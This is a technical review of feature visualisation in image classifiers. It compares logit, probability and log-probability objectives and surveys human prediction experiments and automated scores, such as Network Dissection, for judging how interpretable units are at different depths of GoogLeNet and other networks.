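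At equal logits, the gradient of the log-probability puts a weight of 0.999 on the target's logit and −0.001 on each rival's. The rivals' weights add up to −0.999, so together they contribute roughly the average of their gradients, with the sign reversed. If the average logit hardly changes with the image, this contribution is close to zero, and the log-probability's gradient near this starting point is almost the same as the target logit's. The probability's gradient has the same direction and about a thousandth of the length. So if a probability image goes wrong at this stage, lowering the rivals' logits is not the cause.

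The standard explanation is more convincing when one rival class is strong. If the rival's logit is 10 and all the others, including the target's, are 0, the log-probability's gradient has a weight of about 1 on the target's logit and −0.96 on the rival's. Lowering the rival's logit then helps almost as much as raising the target's. The two weights can also be close in size late in a run. If the target has a probability of 0.70 and a similar-looking class has 0.28, the weights are 0.30 and −0.28.

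This does not obviously make the image worse. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to give an image that also strongly activates "impala", a similar antelope. The activation for "impala" can even be higher. They recommend maximising the softmax or its logarithm instead, since the image should show what is unique to the unit. Heatmaps behave similarly in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016). AlexNet's three highest-scoring classes for a photograph of elephants were all kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for such similar classes look very much alike when computed before the softmax, and rather different when computed after it.

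### Evidence for either explanation

Replacing the probability with its logarithm should help separate the two explanations. The logarithm makes the gradient larger without changing its direction, so it should improve the images if small gradients are to blame and make little difference if rival classes are. Olah and colleagues tried this, and in their experience it seemed no better than using the raw probabilities.

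That result appears to favour the standard explanation, but the choice of optimiser makes this less clear. Olah and colleagues made most of their images with Adam, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a gradient that starts out a thousand times too small still gives steps of about the normal size. If they also used Adam in this comparison, there was little left for the logarithm to correct.

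Adam helps much less with the slowdown at the end. With its usual settings, its running average covers about a thousand steps, so when the gradient suddenly collapses, the updates shrink with it. Optimising either the probability or its logarithm might then leave an image half finished, because the network is already certain, perhaps because of a few patterns that a person would not notice, and neither objective can rise much further. The logit has no such upper limit, so the optimiser keeps adding evidence. This account would fit the observations of Olah and colleagues without attributing them to the rival classes, though nobody seems to have tested it.

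The penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues also limits the probability images. A probability can rise by at most one, so an ascent that starts from an image of zeros cannot reach any image with $\lVert x \rVert^2$ above $1/\lambda$, where the penalty would outweigh the gain. A logit has no such limit, so with the same $\lambda$ for both objectives, the probability images could be much fainter than the logit images. The phrase "not visually prominent" may accurately describe this faintness. The paper does not mention adjusting $\lambda$ for the trial.

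Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, favour the alternative explanation. They suggest that earlier results with the softmax were poor because of ill-conditioned optimisation, meaning gradients whose sizes vary too widely, not because the gradient includes the other classes. They point out that the softmax gradient vanishes as the probability approaches zero. The log-probability worked well in their own experiments, but they combined it with a learned prior, so their results do not show that it would work without one.

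No later study seems to have compared the three objectives for ordinary image visualisations while holding the network, the regularisation and the number of steps fixed. For heatmaps, though, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares logits with probabilities. Methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits, and those based on class activation maps did better with probabilities. For methods that use a single gradient, the better choice varied.

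### When the probability is the right target

Maximising the log-probability finds an image that makes the network as certain as possible. A person who asks for a picture of a class usually wants something else, a plausible image of that class. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\log p(x \mid k) = \log p(x) + \log p(k \mid x) - \log p(k)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the image among natural images of all classes, and $p(k \mid x)$ is the network's class probability, written $p_k$ above. The last term does not depend on the image, so it does not affect the search. If a model of natural images supplies $p(x)$, the right term to add to $\log p(x)$ is the class log-probability. Using the logit instead would also add a LogSumExp term, which is large for any image that strongly activates any class.

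Maximising the log-probability without a model of natural images amounts to treating all images, including noise, as equally likely. In this view, noise that a network labels "bell pepper" with great confidence is a valid solution, and the fault lies in the objective, which doesn't favour natural images.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* puts the equation to work in a step-by-step search. At each step, the program changes the image by

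$$\Delta x = \alpha \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \beta \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} + \eta$$

The term with $\alpha$ moves the image towards natural images in general, and the term with $\beta$ moves it towards the class. The random noise $\eta$ makes the search visit different images instead of settling on one. To estimate the gradient of $\log p(x)$, Nguyen and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from its input. Its output minus its input points approximately towards more probable images.

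Searching directly over pixels worked badly because the autoencoder modelled images poorly and the search moved too slowly from one kind of image to another. The best version searched through codes of 4,096 numbers instead. A generator network turned each code into an image, which the classifier then scored. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from AlexNet's first fully connected layer. The method produced images of 227 × 227 pixels for all 1,000 classes, and many looked almost like photographs.

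The images for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, show the effect of the learned prior on the codes. An earlier method used a generator without this prior, and most of its images were close-ups of a single plant against a green background, similar to the nine training photographs that activated the class output most. The newer images were closer in variety to a random selection of cardoon photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to unit 196 in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which earlier work had identified as a face detector. They obtained human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

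Two features of the method limit what these pictures show about a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately because this worked better, so the images are not exact samples from $p(x \mid k)$. The generator had also learned from photographs what petals and fur look like, so realistic detail may come mostly from the generator. Commenting only on image quality, Olah and colleagues write that strong regularisation with a generative model fixes the problem with probabilities, whatever its cause, and they call the probability a very principled objective in that setting.

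The logit may itself contain a kind of image prior. Srinivas and Fleuret define a joint density $p(x,k) = e^{a_k}/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant, and show that Bayes' rule then recovers the ordinary softmax. Under this definition, LogSumExp is $\log p(x)$ up to a constant, and if all classes are equally common, the logit is $\log p(x \mid k)$ up to a constant. Maximising a logit therefore finds the peaks of an image model implicit in the classifier. This could explain why logits give better-looking images when there is no other prior, but only if the implicit model resembles real images, which classification training does not directly require. When Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks to improve the match between the implicit model and real images, gradients became more structured, and when they reduced the match, gradients became less structured. They also warn that images drawn from the implicit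 model may be of limited use for understanding how the network tells classes apart.

Current image generators use the same decomposition. *Generative Models* (2026) describes classifier guidance for diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the program adds the gradient of a classifier's log-probability to the direction given by the diffusion model. A multiplier sets the strength of this guidance, and at zero the class label has no effect. Guidance makes the images look better but also makes them noticeably less varied.

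*Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical problem in which the classifier's guidance fades as the image takes shape. Ma and colleagues split the log-probability into its logit and LogSumExp parts and found that giving the logit more relative weight improved the images. They explain the difference with a simplified case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The logit's gradient points towards the centre of the target cloud, whereas the log-probability's gradient depends on the differences between that centre and the others. The other classes can therefore matter even with a strong prior. However, Ma and colleagues were trying to generate good images and did not examine what the images reveal about the classifier.

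The closest thing to a controlled comparison concerns three-dimensional shapes. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, visualised a classifier of point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. The classifier distinguishes 40 kinds of object, and a diffusion model served as the prior. Tan ran all three objectives, with these results:

| Objective | Shapes classified as intended | Class and variety score (minimum 1, higher is better) | Distance from real shapes (lower is better) |
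|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.13 | 0.011 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.78 | 0.009 |

The log-probability gave the best shapes by both measures of quality, although the classifier put only 61.5% of them in the intended class. Aeroplanes made with the logit had more stray points, and those made with the probability were malformed. The logit ranked last on quality, the reverse of what Olah and colleagues saw in images. This would be expected from the Bayesian argument when the prior is strong, but point clouds are very different from photographs. Tan's diffusion model also received the class label as an input, so part of any resemblance to an aeroplane came from the prior.

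### What a known name adds

A viewer can check the image for a class output against the class label. A 5b channel has no label, so the viewer has to work out both what the channel responds to and whether the image shows it, often from the same image. Labels make class images easier to judge, but they also make them look more readable than they are, because people see what a label leads them to expect.

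An output unit that represents a named class does not always produce a recognisable image. Without regularisation, the image for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output was noise. Results with regularisation are better. Zhu and Cangelosi maximised the logits for "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" in several networks and found high-level features that matched each class. They infer that these outputs capture the global structure of a class and not just local textures. However, they knew the labels when they looked at the images, which may have influenced their judgement, and an image can match a class through one feature, such as the skin of a pineapple, without showing the whole object.

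In GoogLeNet, the objective gives little reason to expect a class image to show one whole object. Each logit depends only on the averages of the 5b channels, so a feature's position in the grid makes no difference. Several fragments of an object produce the same logit as one complete object if they produce the same averages. Simonyan and colleagues, using a different network, observed that a single image captured different aspects of a class's appearance. Class images can therefore be somewhat jumbled, like the collages of 5b, and the label helps a viewer make sense of them.

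A class image may also show things that merely accompany the class. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes the network's response from what only correlates with it. But if photographs of a class usually share a background, the network can learn to use the background as evidence, and the background then becomes one of the causes and belongs in the image. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images to make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images contained branches or trees but no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one.

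That was a captioning network, but the same thing could happen with a class logit, and the choice of objective would affect which backgrounds appear. Water, for example, might raise the logits of many kinds of fish, so adding it would help maximise the logit for any one of them. It would do little for the log-probability once the other fish are the main rivals, because their logits rise too. A background that occurs with only one class raises both objectives. A viewer can then at least notice from the label that a picture for "bird" contains no bird, whereas a picture of branches from an unnamed 5b channel would suggest a branch detector.

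## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

The prediction task tests whether the idea a person forms from a visualisation of an unlabelled channel is right. Participants study reference images for a channel and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. Their choices are checked against the network's actual activations. In GoogLeNet, people do about as well on most deep layers as on early ones, which is surprising because Olah and colleagues saw mostly collages in layer 5b.

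### The task

In the version Borowski and colleagues designed, each trial is about one channel of GoogLeNet. Nine reference images on one side of the screen activate the channel strongly, and nine on the other side activate it as little as possible. Two query images, both photographs from ImageNet, appear between them. The participant picks the query that seems to activate the channel strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3 and then sees the right answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

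The reference images were either synthetic or dataset examples. The synthetic ones were made with the 2017 recipe, using its published settings, the channel objective and a diversity term. The queries were always photographs because the researchers wanted to know how well people understand the network's behaviour on natural images. In some blocks of trials, participants saw no reference images.

The researchers deliberately made the task easy. They ranked 50,000 photographs by the channel's mean activation, then took one query image from the top 110 and the other from the bottom 20. The resulting accuracy is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much the reference images help than to a typical value.

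The researchers ran two laboratory experiments. Experiment I had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and used 45 channels, five from each inception module. The researchers chose four of the five at random, one from each of the module's parallel branches, and picked the fifth by hand because it looked interpretable. Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no background in the field. It used 80 random channels, 16 each from modules 3a, 4a, 4c, 4e and 5b, and varied how many reference images people saw.

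### Synthetic images against dataset examples

In Experiment I, participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with dataset examples. Without reference images they were close to chance. Dataset examples also made them more confident, and they gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

Dataset examples also had the advantage in later tests. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison online with 130 people for each kind of image and one channel from each module. The margins in the table are two standard errors, a measure of how much the average would vary with other participants.

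| Experiment | Reference images shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Experiment II | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Experiment II | 1 strongly activating | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repetition | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

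Accuracy for synthetic images ranged from 65% to 82% across experiments that used the same network, recipe and number of reference images. The experiments used different people and mostly different channels, so scores for layers tested in different experiments are hard to compare. Expertise probably does not explain the range, since experts and lay participants did about equally well in Experiment II.

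The comparison may favour dataset examples, because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of feature visualisation see its independence from natural images as an advantage, supposedly because it shows more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. That advantage should have helped participants in this experiment, but it did not.

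The synthetic images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs, the resulting images had little colour contrast, looked no more natural and hardly resembled meaningful features.

In Experiment I, accuracy was slightly higher for hand-picked channels than for random ones. The difference was not statistically significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or for dataset examples (p = 0.59), but an analysis that combined both kinds found an effect of selection (p = 0.035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that any effect is small, but with only nine hand-picked channels, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. People also usually select channels for how readable their images look, and selection may affect readability more than it affects prediction.

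### Accuracy from 3a to 5b

Participants in Experiment I did reasonably well on most layers, and Borowski and colleagues found no clear trend with depth. Only the lowest module, 3a, and the highest, 5b, seemed slightly more difficult, for both synthetic images and dataset examples. The researchers describe the results by layer in Experiment II as a replication.

The researchers had expected synthetic images of lower layers to be easier. One 3a channel seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Surprisingly, the stripes were clear in its dataset examples but not in its synthetic images, although participants got 8 and 7 out of 10 right, respectively. The researchers suspect that the diversity term and settings not tuned to each layer spoiled some of the early images. The same worry applies to judging 5b by eye, except that here the method of making the images may have disadvantaged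 an early layer.

How strong is the evidence against a trend? In Experiment I, each layer had five channels, and ten people answered once for each channel and kind of image, which makes 50 answers per layer. If the true accuracy is 82% and all answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{50}} \approx 0.106$$

or about 11 percentage points either way. For the difference between two layers, the margin is about 15 points. A steady decline from 3a to 5b would have to total about 11 points to stand out.

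The answers are not independent, because some channels are harder than others for everyone. For one channel in 5b, only 4 of the 10 participants answered correctly when they saw dataset examples. If all channels had a true accuracy of 92%, a score this low would occur about once in 24,000 channels. Statisticians allow for such clustering by multiplying the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per channel and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same channel. With $m = 10$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the margin of error for one layer grows from 11 to 18 percentage points.

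Experiment II is more precise. Pooling its four ways of presenting the reference images gives 368 answers for each kind of image at each of its five layers. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 5 points, or 11 with the same allowance for clustering. Together, the two experiments make a collapse in accuracy at the top of GoogLeNet unlikely, but they are compatible with a decline of about ten points.

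The dataset examples help separate two explanations for poor accuracy. If a channel has a clear meaning but a bad visualisation, people should do well with photographs and badly with synthetic images, whereas they should do badly with both if the channel has no clear meaning. In 5b both scores seemed slightly lower, which fits Olah and colleagues' judgement that the units there are less meaningful as well as harder to visualise.

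Olah and colleagues reported specific concepts behind hard-to-read images in layer 5a, so the gap between the two scores should be wider there. Borowski and colleagues don't report a wider gap, but their experiment could hardly have detected one. The average gap is 10 points, and the margin of error for a single layer's gap is about 13 points before allowing for clustering, so a gap in 5a of twice the average could have gone unnoticed.

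Individual channels differed much more than layers did. All ten participants answered correctly for the hand-picked 5a channel, whose visualisations show fairly clear bird-like structures, with both synthetic images and photographs. Most people got the 5b channel wrong with photographs, but 9 out of 10 got it right with synthetic images. A 4d channel showed the opposite pattern, with 4 out of 10 correct for synthetic images and 9 out of 10 for photographs. In both cases, the researchers thought the harder set of reference images was too diverse for people to find what the images had in common.

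The participants also rated how intuitive the visualisations were, which is closer to the question of readability. They saw synthetic images and strongly activating photographs for one hand-picked channel from each of 3a, 4b and 5b, and moved a slider between −100 and +100 to show how well the synthetic images explained the photographs. Ratings varied greatly between people and averaged close to neutral. In Experiment II, participants rated the same channels again at the end, and only the rating for the 4b channel had risen significantly. These ratings cannot show whether people find deep layers less intuitive, because they cover only one channel per layer and the hand-picked 5b channel was unlikely to be a typical collage.

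### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People can choose between two different photographs without knowing which part of a photograph causes the unit's response. Olah and colleagues claimed that optimised images show what causes a unit to respond, and the 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested that claim directly.

The researchers took a photograph that activated a channel strongly and covered part of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They tried every position for the square and kept the two versions with the lowest and highest remaining activation. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that activated the channel more. To do this well, they had to know which part of the image the channel depended on.

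Of five groups of 50 people recruited online, four each saw a different kind of reference image and one saw none. Accuracy was 60% without reference images and 67% with synthetic images. It was between 66% and 67% with dataset examples, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

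A simple rule that required no knowledge of the channel, always choosing the version that left the main object more visible, was correct about 63% of the time. Synthetic images helped people predict the effect of an intervention, but people who used them scored only a few percentage points higher than such rules, and the images offered no advantage over photographs.

The study covered all nine modules of GoogLeNet but only two channels in each, so its results by layer are results for 18 individual channels. People performed below chance on one channel in 3b, particularly well on one in 5a, and at or slightly above chance on most others. Fifty people answered for each combination of channel and kind of reference image, which provides good evidence about that channel but very little about its layer.

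Depth may also affect how hard this task is for reasons unrelated to the visualisations. The square covers about 16% of the image. If an early channel responds to a texture that fills the photograph, covering one patch removes about as much of the texture as covering another. A deep channel that responds to a single object may lose most of its activation when the square hides that object. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two versions, so a good score on a deep channel could reflect an easier choice rather than a clearer visualisation.

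### Layer position in nine networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers returned to the original task, with two different photographs as queries, and recruited more than 1,900 people online. The study covers 767 units, about 84 from each of nine networks. Participants gave 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. For each network, the researchers drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, so the wide late layers did not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit with each kind of reference image.

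The best number of optimisation steps and strength of the diversity term depended heavily on the network and the unit's location in it, and in extreme cases differed between two units in the same layer, so they used a program to set both separately for each unit. The program ran the optimisation for at least 2,500 steps, until the gradients became small. It also searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph in the dataset.

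Even with these adjustments, synthetic images helped people less than dataset examples did in all seven networks that had both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they found no method of doing so that they considered sound. No newer network was more interpretable than GoogLeNet with either kind of image. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to give lower prediction scores with synthetic images, but not with dataset examples.

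Synthetic images gave poor results except for a robust ResNet-50, which was trained to withstand adversarial examples. With synthetic images, people predicted its units' responses significantly better than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, and better than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. *Feature Purification* had shown that robust training makes images of deep layers look more meaningful, and this result indicates that it also makes the images more useful. However, the comparison averages over units from many depths, so it does not show whether the deepest layers gained most. Photographs still helped far more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

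Zimmermann and colleagues then asked which layers are more interpretable. They averaged the accuracy of all tested units in each layer and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between that average and the layer's relative position in the network. A value of 1 would mean that average accuracy rises with every deeper layer, and −1 that it falls with every deeper layer.

| Network | Correlation between depth and accuracy | Statistically significant? |
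|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | No |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | No |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | No |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | No |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | No |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | No |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | No |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

In most networks, a layer's position is a poor predictor of how interpretable its units are. The exceptions are the two CLIP networks, which were trained on 400 million captioned images and in which units in deeper layers were more interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers more interpretable and early ones less so. The difference could also come from the training task, since CLIP networks learn to match images with text, whereas the ordinary ResNet and vision transformer learned to classify images.

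All the figures in the table come from trials with dataset examples, so they measure how easily people can work out what a unit does from photographs, not from feature visualisations. The scores for photographs and synthetic images were only moderately correlated in a few networks and showed no general relationship. The released data include the answers for synthetic images, so anyone could calculate the missing correlations. Other work has used the data to develop an automated score.

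Even for photographs, the figure for GoogLeNet is weak evidence that depth makes no difference. The network has nine modules, and with nine points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. If the four branches in each module count as separate layers, the threshold falls to about 0.33. Each module's average is also uncertain. In a pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, so averaging about nine units per module would leave a margin of roughly 10 points either way.

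A rank correlation is also unsuited to the pattern Olah and colleagues described. They saw the images improve up to 4c, the fifth of the nine modules, and get worse after 4e. If accuracy rose steadily from 3a to 4c and fell at the same rate to 5b, the correlation would be zero. Borowski and colleagues found the lowest and highest modules slightly harder than those in between, a weak version of this pattern. A better test would compare the middle modules with those at the two ends, or fit a curve that can rise and fall.

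### Why collages can still help people choose

Suppose a 5b channel responds to several kinds of small brown bird, and its visualisation is a jumble of feathers, twigs and beaks. A person might call the picture nonsense and be unable to describe the channel. If the two query images are a sparrow and a white refrigerator, the brown texture is still enough to choose the sparrow. The texture would help much less in choosing between a sparrow and a squirrel on a branch.

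Participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues reported relying on cues of this kind, including colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. Four trusted their gut feeling more than careful interpretation. The researchers admit that they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and could not explain them. In the study with covered photographs, the 5a channel on which people did so well seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black. A 5b visualisation can preserve such a combination even if every object in it is scrambled.

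The prediction task also ranks photographs by a channel's mean activation, so a feature's position matters little, as with class logits. A collage with the right features in the wrong places may therefore contain most of what a participant needs for this task, but recognising an object in the picture usually depends on how its parts are arranged.

If people succeed mainly through such cues, their accuracy should fall when the two queries are less extreme. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with query photographs nearer the middle of each unit's activation range. They took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy with dataset examples dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic images, which were tested only on the ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy fell close to chance.

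The harder task might be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and something else lower down, because the reference images would then illustrate the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the distribution of activations for 15 units in GoogLeNet and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images. This makes such a split less likely but does not rule it out, because two kinds of photograph can produce overlapping activations that form a single peak.

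The harder queries affected some units more than others, and units that people predicted well in the easy task did not necessarily remain predictable in the harder one. Layers with similar accuracy in the easy task could therefore differ when the queries are less extreme, with either earlier or later layers being easier to predict. The researchers did not run the harder task on GoogLeNet, where it would have allowed a comparison of layers 4c and 5b.

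People can also choose correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating reference images resemble one of the queries, the other query must be the answer, whatever the strongly activating images look like. Some participants in the original experiments described doing this. To measure how much it helps, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*) replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain little or no information about what the unit responds to. Without elimination, people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

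Correcting for the baseline reversed the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, 83% against 80%, but it was only 23 points above its own baseline, while the vision transformer was about 27 points above its own. Baselines may also differ between layers, but Colin and colleagues measured only one for each network. If weakly activating images were more informative for 5b than for 4c, elimination would raise the score for 5b and could hide a decline in what the visualisations contribute.

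The main study used tasks that participants could not answer by ruling out an alternative. They saw one new photograph and clicked where they thought a feature was active, or they described the feature in their own words. Descriptions should be hard to get right from colour alone, so they might separate a 4c image of a wheel from a 5b collage much better than a choice between two photographs does. But the study compared six vision transformers at their last layer only, and it used features found by sparse autoencoders instead of single channels. Participants also always saw a synthetic image together with photographs and heatmaps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test with covered photographs in which 174 people compared visualisation methods, but all the units came from the output layer. Neither experiment can show how accuracy changes with depth.

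## Automated scores compared across layers

Even the largest experiment with people tested too few units to show much about individual layers, but a program can score every channel in a network. Network Dissection counts the channels that match a labelled concept, and the machine interpretability score estimates how well people would do on the prediction task. Network Dissection finds more named objects in the last convolutional layers than in other layers, whereas the machine interpretability score falls near the end of a network. Both sets of results come from photographs, so they measure the interpretability of the units and are only indirect evidence about feature visualisations.

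### Matching channels to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to particular pixels, though textures and scenes apply to whole images. For each channel $k$, the program does the following:

1. It runs the network on every image and finds the activation level $T_k$ that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
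2. It enlarges each of the channel's activation maps to the size of the labelled image.
3. It marks the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These form the region $M_k(x)$ in image $x$.
4. It compares the marked regions with the regions $L_c(x)$ that carry the label for concept $c$.

The comparison uses intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, over the whole dataset:

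$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a channel's marked regions contain 10,000 pixels in total, the regions labelled "dog" contain 40,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The union has 10,000 + 40,000 − 4,000 = 46,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000/46,000, or about 0.087. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if it scores above 0.04, so this one counts as a dog detector even though 60% of its marked pixels lie outside the dog regions. If a channel scores above 0.04 for several concepts, they count only the one with the highest score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect.

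A channel can score not far above the 0.04 threshold and still be useful. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an aeroplane channel with a score of 0.09. Its peak activation alone separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From colours to objects

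In their extended account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had human raters look at the image patches that most activated each channel of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the table, a channel is interpretable if raters accepted another person's description of it. The last column gives the share of Network Dissection's own labels for these channels that raters accepted.

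| Layer | Interpretable channels | Colour or texture | Object, part or scene | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 151 | 71% |

(A few channels for materials make up the difference in most rows.) Colours and textures account for nearly all the interpretable channels in conv1 and less than a fifth of those in conv5. The share of interpretable channels also rises from conv2 onwards. This rise is better evidence that interpretability increases with depth than the change in subject matter is, because a texture can be as easy to name as a lamp.

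In VGG-16, also trained on scenes, the number of object classes matched keeps rising up to the last convolutional layer. In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to label the images and tested 1,825 concepts. The third-last convolutional layer matched 28 object classes and 25 kinds of part, and the last matched 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors at higher layers in GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

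GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, 5b, matched fewer different concepts than VGG-16's, although it has twice as many channels. This fits the view of Olah and colleagues that 5b units often lack a particular meaning. It could also mean that many 5b channels match the same few concepts, because the count includes each concept only once.

### Why the count favours deep layers

A low count of matched concepts in an early layer partly reflects gaps in Broden's vocabulary. Broden has labels for 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and it has no category for edges or curves. A layer of perfect colour detectors could therefore match at most 11 different concepts. Raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions of interpretable conv1 channels but only 37% of the automatic labels, and Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result to the vocabulary.

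The overlap formula adds to this bias. Every pixel in Broden carries one of the 11 colour names, so an average colour covers about 9.1% of all pixels, while a channel's marked regions cover about 0.5%. Even if every marked pixel had the right colour, the score would be only 0.5/9.1, or 0.055. To pass the threshold, about 74% of the marked pixels must have that colour. For an object that covers 0.5% of pixels, the channel passes with only 8% of its marked pixels on the object. No channel can qualify as a detector of a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the dataset. (This calculation assumes that the channel is equally active in images with and without object labels.)

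Wider layers also have more chances to match a concept. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 channels to 768, the number of different concepts it matched rose considerably, but it rose little more with 1,024 or 2,048 channels. GoogLeNet's modules widen with depth, so the raw count could rise even if a typical channel became no clearer. Zhou and colleagues also divide the count by the number of channels, which corrects for width but lowers the score of layers where several channels match the same concept.

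Network Dissection keeps only the best match for each channel, so it can also count polysemantic units as ordinary detectors. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues show one channel of layer 4e that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Olah and colleagues warned about such units in the same layer of the ImageNet version.

Colin and colleagues object more generally that the method treats agreement with a labelled concept as interpretability, and report that the two do not necessarily coincide. The count also measures units, not their visualisations, so a 5a channel for brass instruments could get an excellent score even if its visualisation were hard to read.

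Where named concepts appear depends on a network's task as well as its depth. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers. The match with objects and parts peaked at the fifth of its 15 layers, which had 19 object channels and 41 part channels. The late position of objects in a classifier therefore reflects its task of turning pixels into categories.

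### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, scored units without a vocabulary of concepts. They kept the prediction task, with photographs as reference images, but had a program choose between the two queries. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier tried to predict people's scores from activation patterns alone, in their 2023 study, but found no meaningful relation between the scores and how localised or sparse a unit's activations were.

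The program relies on DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. Call the strongly activating reference images $E^+$, the weakly activating ones $E^-$, and the corresponding queries $q^+$ and $q^-$. The program first calculates $s(q,E)$, the average similarity between a query and a set of reference images. It then calculates how much closer each query is to the strongly activating set:

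$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

The probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The machine interpretability score of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different photographs. The constant $\alpha = 0.16$ controls the program's confidence, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had judged. The published formula multiplies by $\alpha$, but the researchers presumably divided by it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above 0.65, and the paper reports averages up to 0.99.

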